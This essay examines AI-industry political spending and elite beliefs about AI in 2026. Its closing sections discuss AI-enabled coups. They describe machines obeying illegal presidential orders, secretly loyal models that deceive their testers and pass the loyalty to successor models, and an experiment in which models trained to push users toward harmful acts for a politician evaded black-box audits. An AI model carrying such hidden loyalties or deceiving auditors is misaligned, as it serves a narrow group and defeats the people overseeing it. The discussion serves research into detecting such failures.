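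It is just as hard to say what effect the election money had. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024. He lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by 11, so he might well have lost without Fairshake's advertising. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

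Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White shows that this rate means little, because Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. It had claimed a 91% success rate in 2024 after a similar mix of safe and difficult races. A committee can raise its rate as high as it likes by making small gifts to candidates who would win anyway, though such gifts might still earn some goodwill.

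Crypto spending was more successful in primaries, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. Of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, $30.8 million backed winners. But they also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won the nomination and the seat.

### Leading the Future and its rivals

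Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation and one set of national AI rules, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, Sataua (2026) found in election filings that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Like Fairshake, the network has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

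Leading the Future's first important target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

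The industry had split before the primary. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) doubled its support to $40 million and said the group could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. This restricts Anthropic's own money, but a group that gets $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First, and Sledge mentions no such limit on that gift.

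OpenAI split internally as well. Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June he felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group represented its views. In July, some OpenAI employees promised a total of more than $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. OpenAI's researchers had shown in 2023 that they could overrule its board, and a donor who needs their work has reason to listen to them on politics too.

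More opponents of Leading the Future appeared in the autumn. By mid-October the Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and another new committee, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million of spending. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also reports that the committee, whose mission is to discourage regulation, had given $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, who wanted more regulation and co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

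### The 2026 results

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Both networks won some of the best-documented contests and lost others.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
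| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and an allied committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | American Mission: $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Think Big: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

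Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and made the industry's support a campaign issue. Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and on election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports. With opposition this strong, a donation can lose a candidate more votes than the advertising it pays for wins. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

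These results are weak evidence of the money's effect. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, but Republicans in general did badly that night. Committees also choose which races to fund, and sometimes spend the most where their candidate is struggling. A fair test would compare similar candidates with and without the money, but no one has published such a comparison for 2026.

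Other wealthy donors did badly too. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists the defeats of Musk's candidate in Texas and of two billionaires who ran themselves, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson. But a California wealth tax, which the state's richest residents had good reason to fear, was trailing in the count.

Fairshake had an advantage in 2024 because hardly anyone else cared about crypto regulation. AI developers tried the same method on a subject that affected people's jobs and electricity supply, and a rival group of donors from their own industry opposed them. The method may work better on narrower questions that voters have little reason to follow, such as which companies a reporting rule covers.

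### The Senate bill blocked in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, blocking the bill that day.

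Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier AI developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

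Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and he presented AI as a race with China. He was also working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that same day that that bill might not appear before the election. An earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

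On the day of the objection, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with President Trump at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on safety. Cruz and Leading the Future both want one national standard. Neither fact shows that money or access caused the objection. Cruz had held these views for years, and any single senator could have stopped a bill that had not been through a committee.

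The episode shows why it is easier to block a law than to pass one. The bill's supporters needed either silence from every senator or a long process in both chambers followed by the president's signature, while opponents needed only one objection. An industry that is content with the present rules can win without persuading most of Congress, and perhaps without spending much.

### State laws that passed anyway

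State legislatures have proved harder to stop. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which industry groups opposed but Anthropic endorsed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores.

The opposition had some effect. California's law is much less demanding than the bill Newsom vetoed, and New York's governor obtained amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Industry groups have also turned to Congress, where one federal law could override every state's rules. In July 2025, before either governor had signed their state's law, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Several of the largest technology companies had supported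 the idea of a moratorium.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

If political money reliably bought favourable laws, companies should spend far more on it than they do. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines this puzzle, which Gordon Tullock had raised decades earlier. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion that year. Most political action committees gave candidates much less than the law allowed.

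The three also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed how legislators voted. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. Legislators' own beliefs, parties and constituents explained far more of how they voted. The three concluded that most donors give because they care about politics, enjoy taking part and can afford it, much as other people give to charity or go to football matches.

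Their data predate *Citizens United*, but the puzzle remains. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. The AI industry's entire $180 million is less than 0.01% of their combined value, so it would pay for itself if it raised that value by even 0.01%.

Companies may spend little on politics because money buys less than donors hope, as the 2026 results suggest, or because each company leaves the spending to others. They may also be able to rely on threats. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan argue that a group can influence a legislator by threatening to fund an opponent. If the legislator gives in, the group spends nothing, and its influence doesn't appear in the filings.

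A political committee can restrain many more legislators than it can afford to attack, as long as they believe its attacks work. Suppose it has $100 million and needs $10 million to attack one legislator. If ten legislators defy it, it can attack them all. If 100 defy it, it can attack only ten, so each faces a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. Legislators are therefore safer acting together, but each has a reason to wait for the others to go first. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that its losses in 2026 have reduced it.

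Studies of recorded votes may also miss influence exerted before a vote. A company that persuades a committee to drop a clause, or never to hold a hearing, has changed the law without changing any vote. The experiment on congressional meetings makes this more likely, since senior officials make such decisions. But it measured who got a meeting and did not track what happened afterwards.

### Do the rich get their way?

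*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) measures influence by policy outcomes rather than spending. It uses 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, their proxy for economic elites, and recorded which large interest groups supported or opposed it. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

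Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on policy once the influence of affluent people and interest groups was taken into account. On their scale, the effect was 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Middle-income opinion seemed to matter when considered alone, because changes that middle-income people liked were more likely to happen. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four-fifths of them favoured. They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they were. Even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time.

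Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found in *When Do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Bashir (2015) argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that when the two groups' opinions overlap this much, the original method can make the middle class look powerless even if it isn't.

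Gilens and Page accept that the overlap exists, but argue that middle-income people often get what they want only because richer people want it too, which they call democracy by coincidence. This matters if the two groups later disagree, for instance about how to tax the profits of AI. The most direct evidence on what happens then comes from the 185 disagreements, in which the rich did barely better. The study offers stronger evidence that organised interest groups have influence, and their positions had almost no correlation with those of the average citizen.

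The 90th percentile of household income was also about $146,000 in 2012, which describes a comfortable professional family more than a political donor. The surveys included far too few very rich people to measure their views separately, so neither Gilens and Page nor their critics can say how much more influence someone gains by giving $25 million.

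## What part do shared beliefs about technology play?

Marc Andreessen, who gave Leading the Future $25 million, stands to profit from light regulation of AI. He also argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Both motives can be real, and a donor who has both may give more than the expected profit alone would justify. A shared belief also helps a coalition attract recruits and makes them more willing to trust each other, even if some members only pretend to hold it. Members can also use it to excuse conduct they would normally condemn, or to present private gain as public service. The best evidence that people sincerely hold a belief is what they do when it conflicts with their self-interest.

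### Recruitment

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) explains that talk of an inevitable future attracts followers and money. Investors who expect AI to surpass people want to own part of it early, and the data centres they pay for make the prediction look more credible. The paper compares this to religion, where a promise can keep followers committed without coming true, partly because its details stay vague. Believers can treat a setback as a reason to invest more.

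*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose followers use evidence to judge where their money and careers will help others most. For them, the chance to work on AI safety at Anthropic was itself a selective incentive, a benefit they could get only by joining.

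Taking a job is good evidence of belief only if the job pays less than the alternatives. Suppose an engineer can earn $400,000 elsewhere. A start-up that offers $250,000 will mostly attract people who care about its purpose, but one that offers $1 million will attract almost anyone. Anthropic now has over 5,000 employees and a market value of more than $1 trillion, so joining it is weaker evidence of belief than it once was.

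Leaving a company can reveal more about a person's beliefs. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. This is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but we can infer little from it about the colleagues who stayed, who may have thought they could do more good inside the company.

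### Trust

People who share a belief can predict each other more easily. Two founders who both fear that unsafe AI could kill everyone may leave much out of their contract, because each expects the other to refuse the same deals. This saves time and legal fees, and that predictability matters most where no court could enforce a promise.

The same belief can also make partners more suspicious of one another, as it did among OpenAI's founders. The more powerful they expected AGI to be, the more they stood to lose by misjudging a partner.

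Someone who only pretends to share the belief can exploit this trust. If a member keeps a promise when breaking it would be profitable and hard to detect, they are probably sincere. Willingness to accept outside checks is weaker evidence, since sincere people may resist them too. But checks protect outsiders whether or not the member is sincere.

### Exceptions to ordinary limits

Andreessen set out his beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay published on his investment firm's website in October 2023. It argues that lasting growth depends on technology and that free markets are the best way to produce it. It says AI could prevent many deaths from disease and accidents, and it calls deaths that result from holding AI back "a form of murder". Its list of enemies, which it says are bad ideas and not bad people, includes existential risk, the precautionary principle, and trust and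 safety (the technology industry's name for work on preventing abuse).

The claim that delay is murder makes almost any rule that causes delay look wrong, but it leaves out the deaths that delay might prevent. Suppose a year's delay would cause a million deaths because cures came later, but would also make a disaster that killed all eight billion people less likely. The delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of disaster by more than one in 8,000. Nobody can measure the deaths from delay or the change in risk well enough to settle the matter. People who fear AI can also be tempted by this arithmetic, because almost any measure looks justified if it might save eight billion lives.

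Anthropic makes a different argument for an exception. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, the company accepts that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build AI "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful ones.

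Whether the bet is a good one depends on how much a new competitor speeds up the race. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a careless developer leads, c the chance if a careful one does, and q the chance that the careful newcomer takes the lead. Entering the race reduces the risk by q × (r − c), but it also adds some risk, s, by making everyone hurry. It makes the world safer only if

q × (r − c) > s.

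With r at 20%, c at 10% and q at 25%, entry cuts the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If it also adds three points by speeding up competition, the newcomer has raised the risk overall. A founder has to estimate all of these numbers, and most people tend to overrate how careful they are and how likely they are to succeed.

The premise that others will build AI anyway can also be true for each developer but false for all of them together. Three companies might each be willing to stop if the other two did, yet all continue because each expects the others to continue. The argument has helped create several competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. The argument also becomes weaker as a company succeeds,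 since a leader has more influence over the pace of development than a company trying to catch up.

Anyone who sincerely builds AI only because others will should welcome an enforceable limit on everyone, while someone using that argument as cover would support limits in general but find a fault in every workable proposal. A company's sincerity would also be easier to judge if it said in advance what would make it stop, and accepted that a rival could use the same justification.

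### Private gain as public service

The manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, with the rest going to society. By that estimate, people who get rich from technology appear to have given society far more than they kept.

That argument has merit, but it doesn't rule out concentrated power. If AI created $50 trillion of value, 2% would still be $1 trillion. Nordhaus's estimate is also an average for past American innovations, many of which rivals could copy. A developer that nobody could catch might keep a far larger share. The figure also measures only money, so it doesn't show who would make the important decisions. The manifesto does list monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among its enemies, but it relies on markets to prevent the first two.

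Critics noticed how well Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism suits his interests. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejected the manifesto's claim to be neither. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the New York Times reported that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires' income led Andreessen to support Trump's campaign. He may also have believed that the tax would harm innovation, as his philosophy implies. His response to a policy that served the public but cost his firm money, such as strict enforcement against a monopoly in which it had invested, would better show whether he acts on belief or self-interest.

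### Whose beliefs shape the technology?

A few people can act on their beliefs on a scale that nobody else can match. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), law professor Julie Cohen defines oligarchy as extreme wealth that its owners use to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. She argues that technology oligarchs owe their power partly to inventive company law, which can leave founders in control as a business grows, and partly to their companies' role as infrastructure that millions of people cannot avoid.

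Cohen thinks oligarchs capture government differently from ordinary capitalists. Oligarchs usually want to protect their own enrichment, but in the United States they are now also trying to remake financial and public institutions to gain more direct control over them. Cohen treats space colonisation and the pursuit of AGI as part of the same effort, since both would let a few men decide humanity's future.

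The theory fits Musk, who controls several companies and has pursued both projects. It fits OpenAI less well, because Altman held no direct equity in 2023 and kept his position only because staff and Microsoft supported him. Founders' unusual control is also easier to show than a desire to determine the future alone.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to overlapping ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several promise that technology will transform human beings or let them settle space, while longtermism gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that promises of utopia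 and warnings of extinction both lead people to build AGI while evading responsibility for present harms.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should instead build tools with defined purposes. This argument would hold even if their account of AGI's roots in eugenics were wrong. If the account is right, that still would not make the goal of AGI mistaken. Their label "TESCREAL" groups together people who want opposite things for AI. Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the race to superintelligence, comes from the rationalist movement, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed AI up.

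Vertesi and colleagues are less concerned with private beliefs. They use "the Project of AI" to mean the joint effort by financiers and companies to build AI and, through it, networks of wealth and power. They argue that five debates act as decoys, drawing attention away from that effort and often advancing it. The debates are about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. Some decoys are deliberate, but well-meaning critics create others. In 2023, for example, academics and charities recast their work as about AI, or against it, because funding was available for such work.

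They argue that the vagueness of the word "safety" lets a company reassure the public while distinguishing its product for investors. They also cite Altman's request in May 2023 that Congress create an agency to issue a limited number of licences to AI developers, which could have protected the companies already in the lead.

The paper is persuasive that a debate about chatbot errors can leave ownership unexamined. But Vertesi and colleagues think that criticism, public participation and regulation can all help the industry, so it is less clear what evidence would count against their theory. Leading the Future's donors evidently did not consider regulation a harmless distraction, because they spent more than $8 million opposing a legislator who had written regulations. A fair test would be whether attention to safety displaced work on ownership and competition. The FTC was still able to investigate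 the cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic at the height of the safety debate.

### Do AI safety advocates seek power too?

Richard Ngo, who was then working at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. Ngo attributed this to the community's focus on outcomes, its sense of urgency and its preference for persuading elites, and expected other people to resist. Ngo recommended that the community do more to earn legitimacy and become competent in many fields, but stressed that its members could seek power without being selfish or even wrong.

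In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy paid for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on distant catastrophes and adopting licensing rules that favoured leading developers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

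Such fellowships are legal and common, and scientific societies have sponsored them in Congress since 1973. Fellows advise legislators, who make the decisions, but this free expert help gives some causes more attention than others, just as lobbyists' help does. Disclosing who pays for the fellowships would let legislators take this into account, and advocates could show good faith by supporting rules that also limited their own influence.

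Several readers disputed Ngo's description. Some said that there was no single safety community, and one wanted a careful comparison with similar movements, such as the campaign against climate change. Ngo answered the objection that ordinary networking hardly counts as seeking power by arguing that one networking event means little, but someone who pitches to powerful people at every opportunity is clearly after influence. A comparison with other movements would be the best way to settle the dispute, but the essay did not provide one.

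Ngo, who has since left OpenAI, argued in a later comment that AGI companies heavily captured "AI safety". The two criticisms are compatible. A movement that wants to influence frontier AI has good reason to work with the companies building it, and may come to depend on them for jobs and access. Ngo adds that rationalists and effective altruists are reluctant to examine how incentives distort their own thinking.

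### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite having warned that such AI could escape human control and leave power in few hands. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

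The signatories included Soares, Torres and Verdon, who agree on little else about AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said they all saw the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Hendrycks was describing self-deception, but the statement's complaint about branding suggests something more calculated. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. The share sale still raised over $81 billion.

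The charge about lobbying rests partly on a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices and that leaked in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this standard might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

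Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. Some of its chief executive's ideas about slowing the frontier were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that a company circulates the text it is asking for, so such a weak draft was a bad sign. Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Anthropic says it builds AI because others will, and strong rules for everyone would make that reason less pressing, so the draft is awkward for the company.

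Other evidence suggests that the beliefs are sincere. Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). A company that chose its beliefs purely for profit would be unlikely to choose one that angered the government. But the belief also attracts staff and customers, so Anthropic might accept that risk for commercial reasons. Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose every risk they can think of.

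Ten days after the statement, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's answer to the company's safety critics. The spokesperson said Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially and by making companies compete on safety. The spokesperson also said the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people at the center.

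The two sides are partly answering different questions. The signatories judge Anthropic against what would be safe, while the company's argument holds if Anthropic is merely safer than whoever would otherwise lead. Anthropic could therefore be the most careful developer and still be dangerous. Evidence that rivals had copied its precautions would support the company's answer, while evidence that they had mainly copied its pace would support the signatories.

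### Does benefiting from a belief make it wrong?

Many of these arguments conclude that people are wrong because they benefit from what they believe. This does not follow, because whether AI will cure diseases or escape control depends on the technology, not on who profits from the prediction. The same reasoning would also discredit Anthropic's critics, whose charges could be correct even though they have interests of their own. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and the Center for AI Safety depends on public concern about AI for its influence.

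A person's financial interest in a claim makes their word weaker evidence for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is safe. An independent expert would call it safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it were not, so the expert's assurance raises the chance to 67%. The developer would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not, so the developer's assurance raises the chance only to 23%. A listener should largely ignore the developer's assurance, but it gives them no reason to think the system less safe than before.

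Even an unsupported admission from the developer that the system was unsafe would be much stronger evidence, because the developer would rarely say so falsely. General warnings about the dangers of AI are harder to interpret, since they can also advertise how powerful a company's products are.

Interests can also make a belief common without anyone lying. If investors fund only founders who expect AI to be enormously valuable, the founders who succeed will mostly be people who sincerely expect it. Staff who stop believing this leave, and people who share the company's view replace them. Everyone who remains may be sincere, but their agreement would be poor evidence for the belief, because the company would have ended up with people who agreed whether or not it was true.

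## How could AI reduce the number of people a group needs?

A coalition whose members share a belief still depends on people who may stop believing it. Staff can resign, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, or threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Rulers have the same problem on a larger scale, because they need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do these people's work, a ruler would no longer have to win them over.

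### Refusal as a check on power

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. He left office the following August.

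In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and even dictators need the support of their armies.

But one soldier's refusal may achieve little if the others obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mainly a coordination problem among soldiers. Most of them want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters often seize a broadcasting station early to convince everyone that they have already won.

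Suppose an army has ten equal units, and a coup succeeds if six support it. Each commander will join only if they expect at least five others to join. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails. If a broadcast convinces them all that the others have joined, they all join and it succeeds. Their opinion of the government may be the same in both cases.

This helps explain how a very small force can win. Davidson and colleagues report that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. It also helps explain why coups are rare in long-established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

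Now suppose machines that obey the plotter replace the soldiers in three of the ten units. The plotter then needs three human commanders instead of six, and can show them that three units have already moved. If machines replace the soldiers in six units, the plotter needs no human commanders.

### How large could an AI workforce be?

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers the largest AI company could run by 2030. They use a forecast from Epoch AI that such a company would have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and they assume that the company gets 40% of that in practice:

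10^8 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^23 operations a second.

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI could match a person with the same amount of computation, the company could run between

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million copies and 10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion copies.

The range spans a factor of 10,000, all of it from uncertainty about the brain. If the company had a tenth as many chips, both ends would fall by a factor of ten. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, because recent progress in AI points to the lower estimates for the brain and AI would probably find ways to use chips more efficiently.

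An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average US worker works about 1,800, so the copies would equal between 5 million and 50 billion workers. Even the low figure would be a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million full-time researchers. The company could instead run fewer copies at higher speed, such as 10,000 that each think 100 times as fast as a person.

The calculation behind these figures assumes, without giving evidence, that AI matches people operation for operation. It also assumes that the company uses all of its computing power to run AI workers, though it would need some to train new models. A million copies of one system may share blind spots, so they could be less useful than a million people with different ideas.

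A copy of an AI system in a data centre cannot guard a building or repair a power line without a robot. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They accept that robotics needs significant technical progress before robots can match people at every kind of manual work.

### Singular loyalty

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group rather than to law or an institution. It could come about without anyone planning a coup. For example, an army that fears falling behind a rival might replace some of its soldiers with machines. The president, who is commander-in-chief, asks that the machines follow presidential orders, which sounds reasonable. The designers train them to obey both the president and the law, but don't specify which takes priority. Later, the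 president gives an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, and the machines carry it out.

A president could also replace officials with AI systems that check only briefly whether an order is legal before following it. This would be especially dangerous in electoral commissions and other bodies that exist to restrain the president. After a coup, a ruler could replace even close allies, so the "winning coalition", selectorate theory's term for the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, might shrink to almost nobody.

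For AI to reduce the number of people a group needs, it must be able to fully do a soldier's or an official's job, and institutions must use it widely. Within an army, a few automated units may be enough if the others stand aside.

Automation could also make a coup harder. In the example with ten units, suppose machines run five of them and always refuse to take part. The plotter can then get at most five units, which is too few to succeed. A human commander might join because of a bribe or fear of being on the losing side, but these machines would not.

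Machines that refuse orders at the right time are hard to build. The designers must decide what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, or when it has only the president's account of the facts. Generals may also dislike weapons that question orders. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. Among other rules, they recommend dividing command of the machines among several people, which would bring back some of the need for agreement.

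### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or small group. It matters most in institutions that would never knowingly accept a system loyal to an outsider.

The main worry is the chief executive of an AI company. Suppose AI systems have replaced most of the company's researchers and obey the chief executive, who has them build a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next model. That model helps design its successors and passes the loyalty on. Years later, an army tests one of these successors, finds nothing wrong and starts using it, and the system behaves normally until the chief executive needs it.

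This requires AI that can do nearly all of the research with little human oversight. The AI must also serve whoever secretly controls it, even in situations nobody planned for, and deceive the people who test it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this kind of loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger.

The plan could fail if an employee noticed and told someone, which is why removing human researchers is so important to the scenario. Investigators might also find traces in the code or the training data, or later training might accidentally weaken the loyalty. An army that buys from several independent companies would have some protection even if it missed a problem in one company's system. But if the leading company is far ahead, nobody outside it may have the skill to examine its models.

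### Experiments with hidden loyalties

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought models could already learn to deceive users about their intentions, but only in basic, easily discovered ways. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*).

Researchers further trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that favoured a particular politician. The models were meant to do this only if users already held extreme views that would help that politician, and to behave like normal assistants in all other conversations.

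The loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to produce it, whatever the model's size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with black-box auditing, in which the auditors can question a model but cannot look inside it or see its training data. They used five scripted techniques and gave the auditors different amounts of information.

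| What the auditors knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of conversation that sets off the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the kind of conversation | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

Each rate comes from only 30 replies, and a technique that worked one time in 20 would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing in 30 attempts. But none of the five techniques worked on any of the three models until the auditors knew the politician's name, a total of 1,350 replies without a detection.

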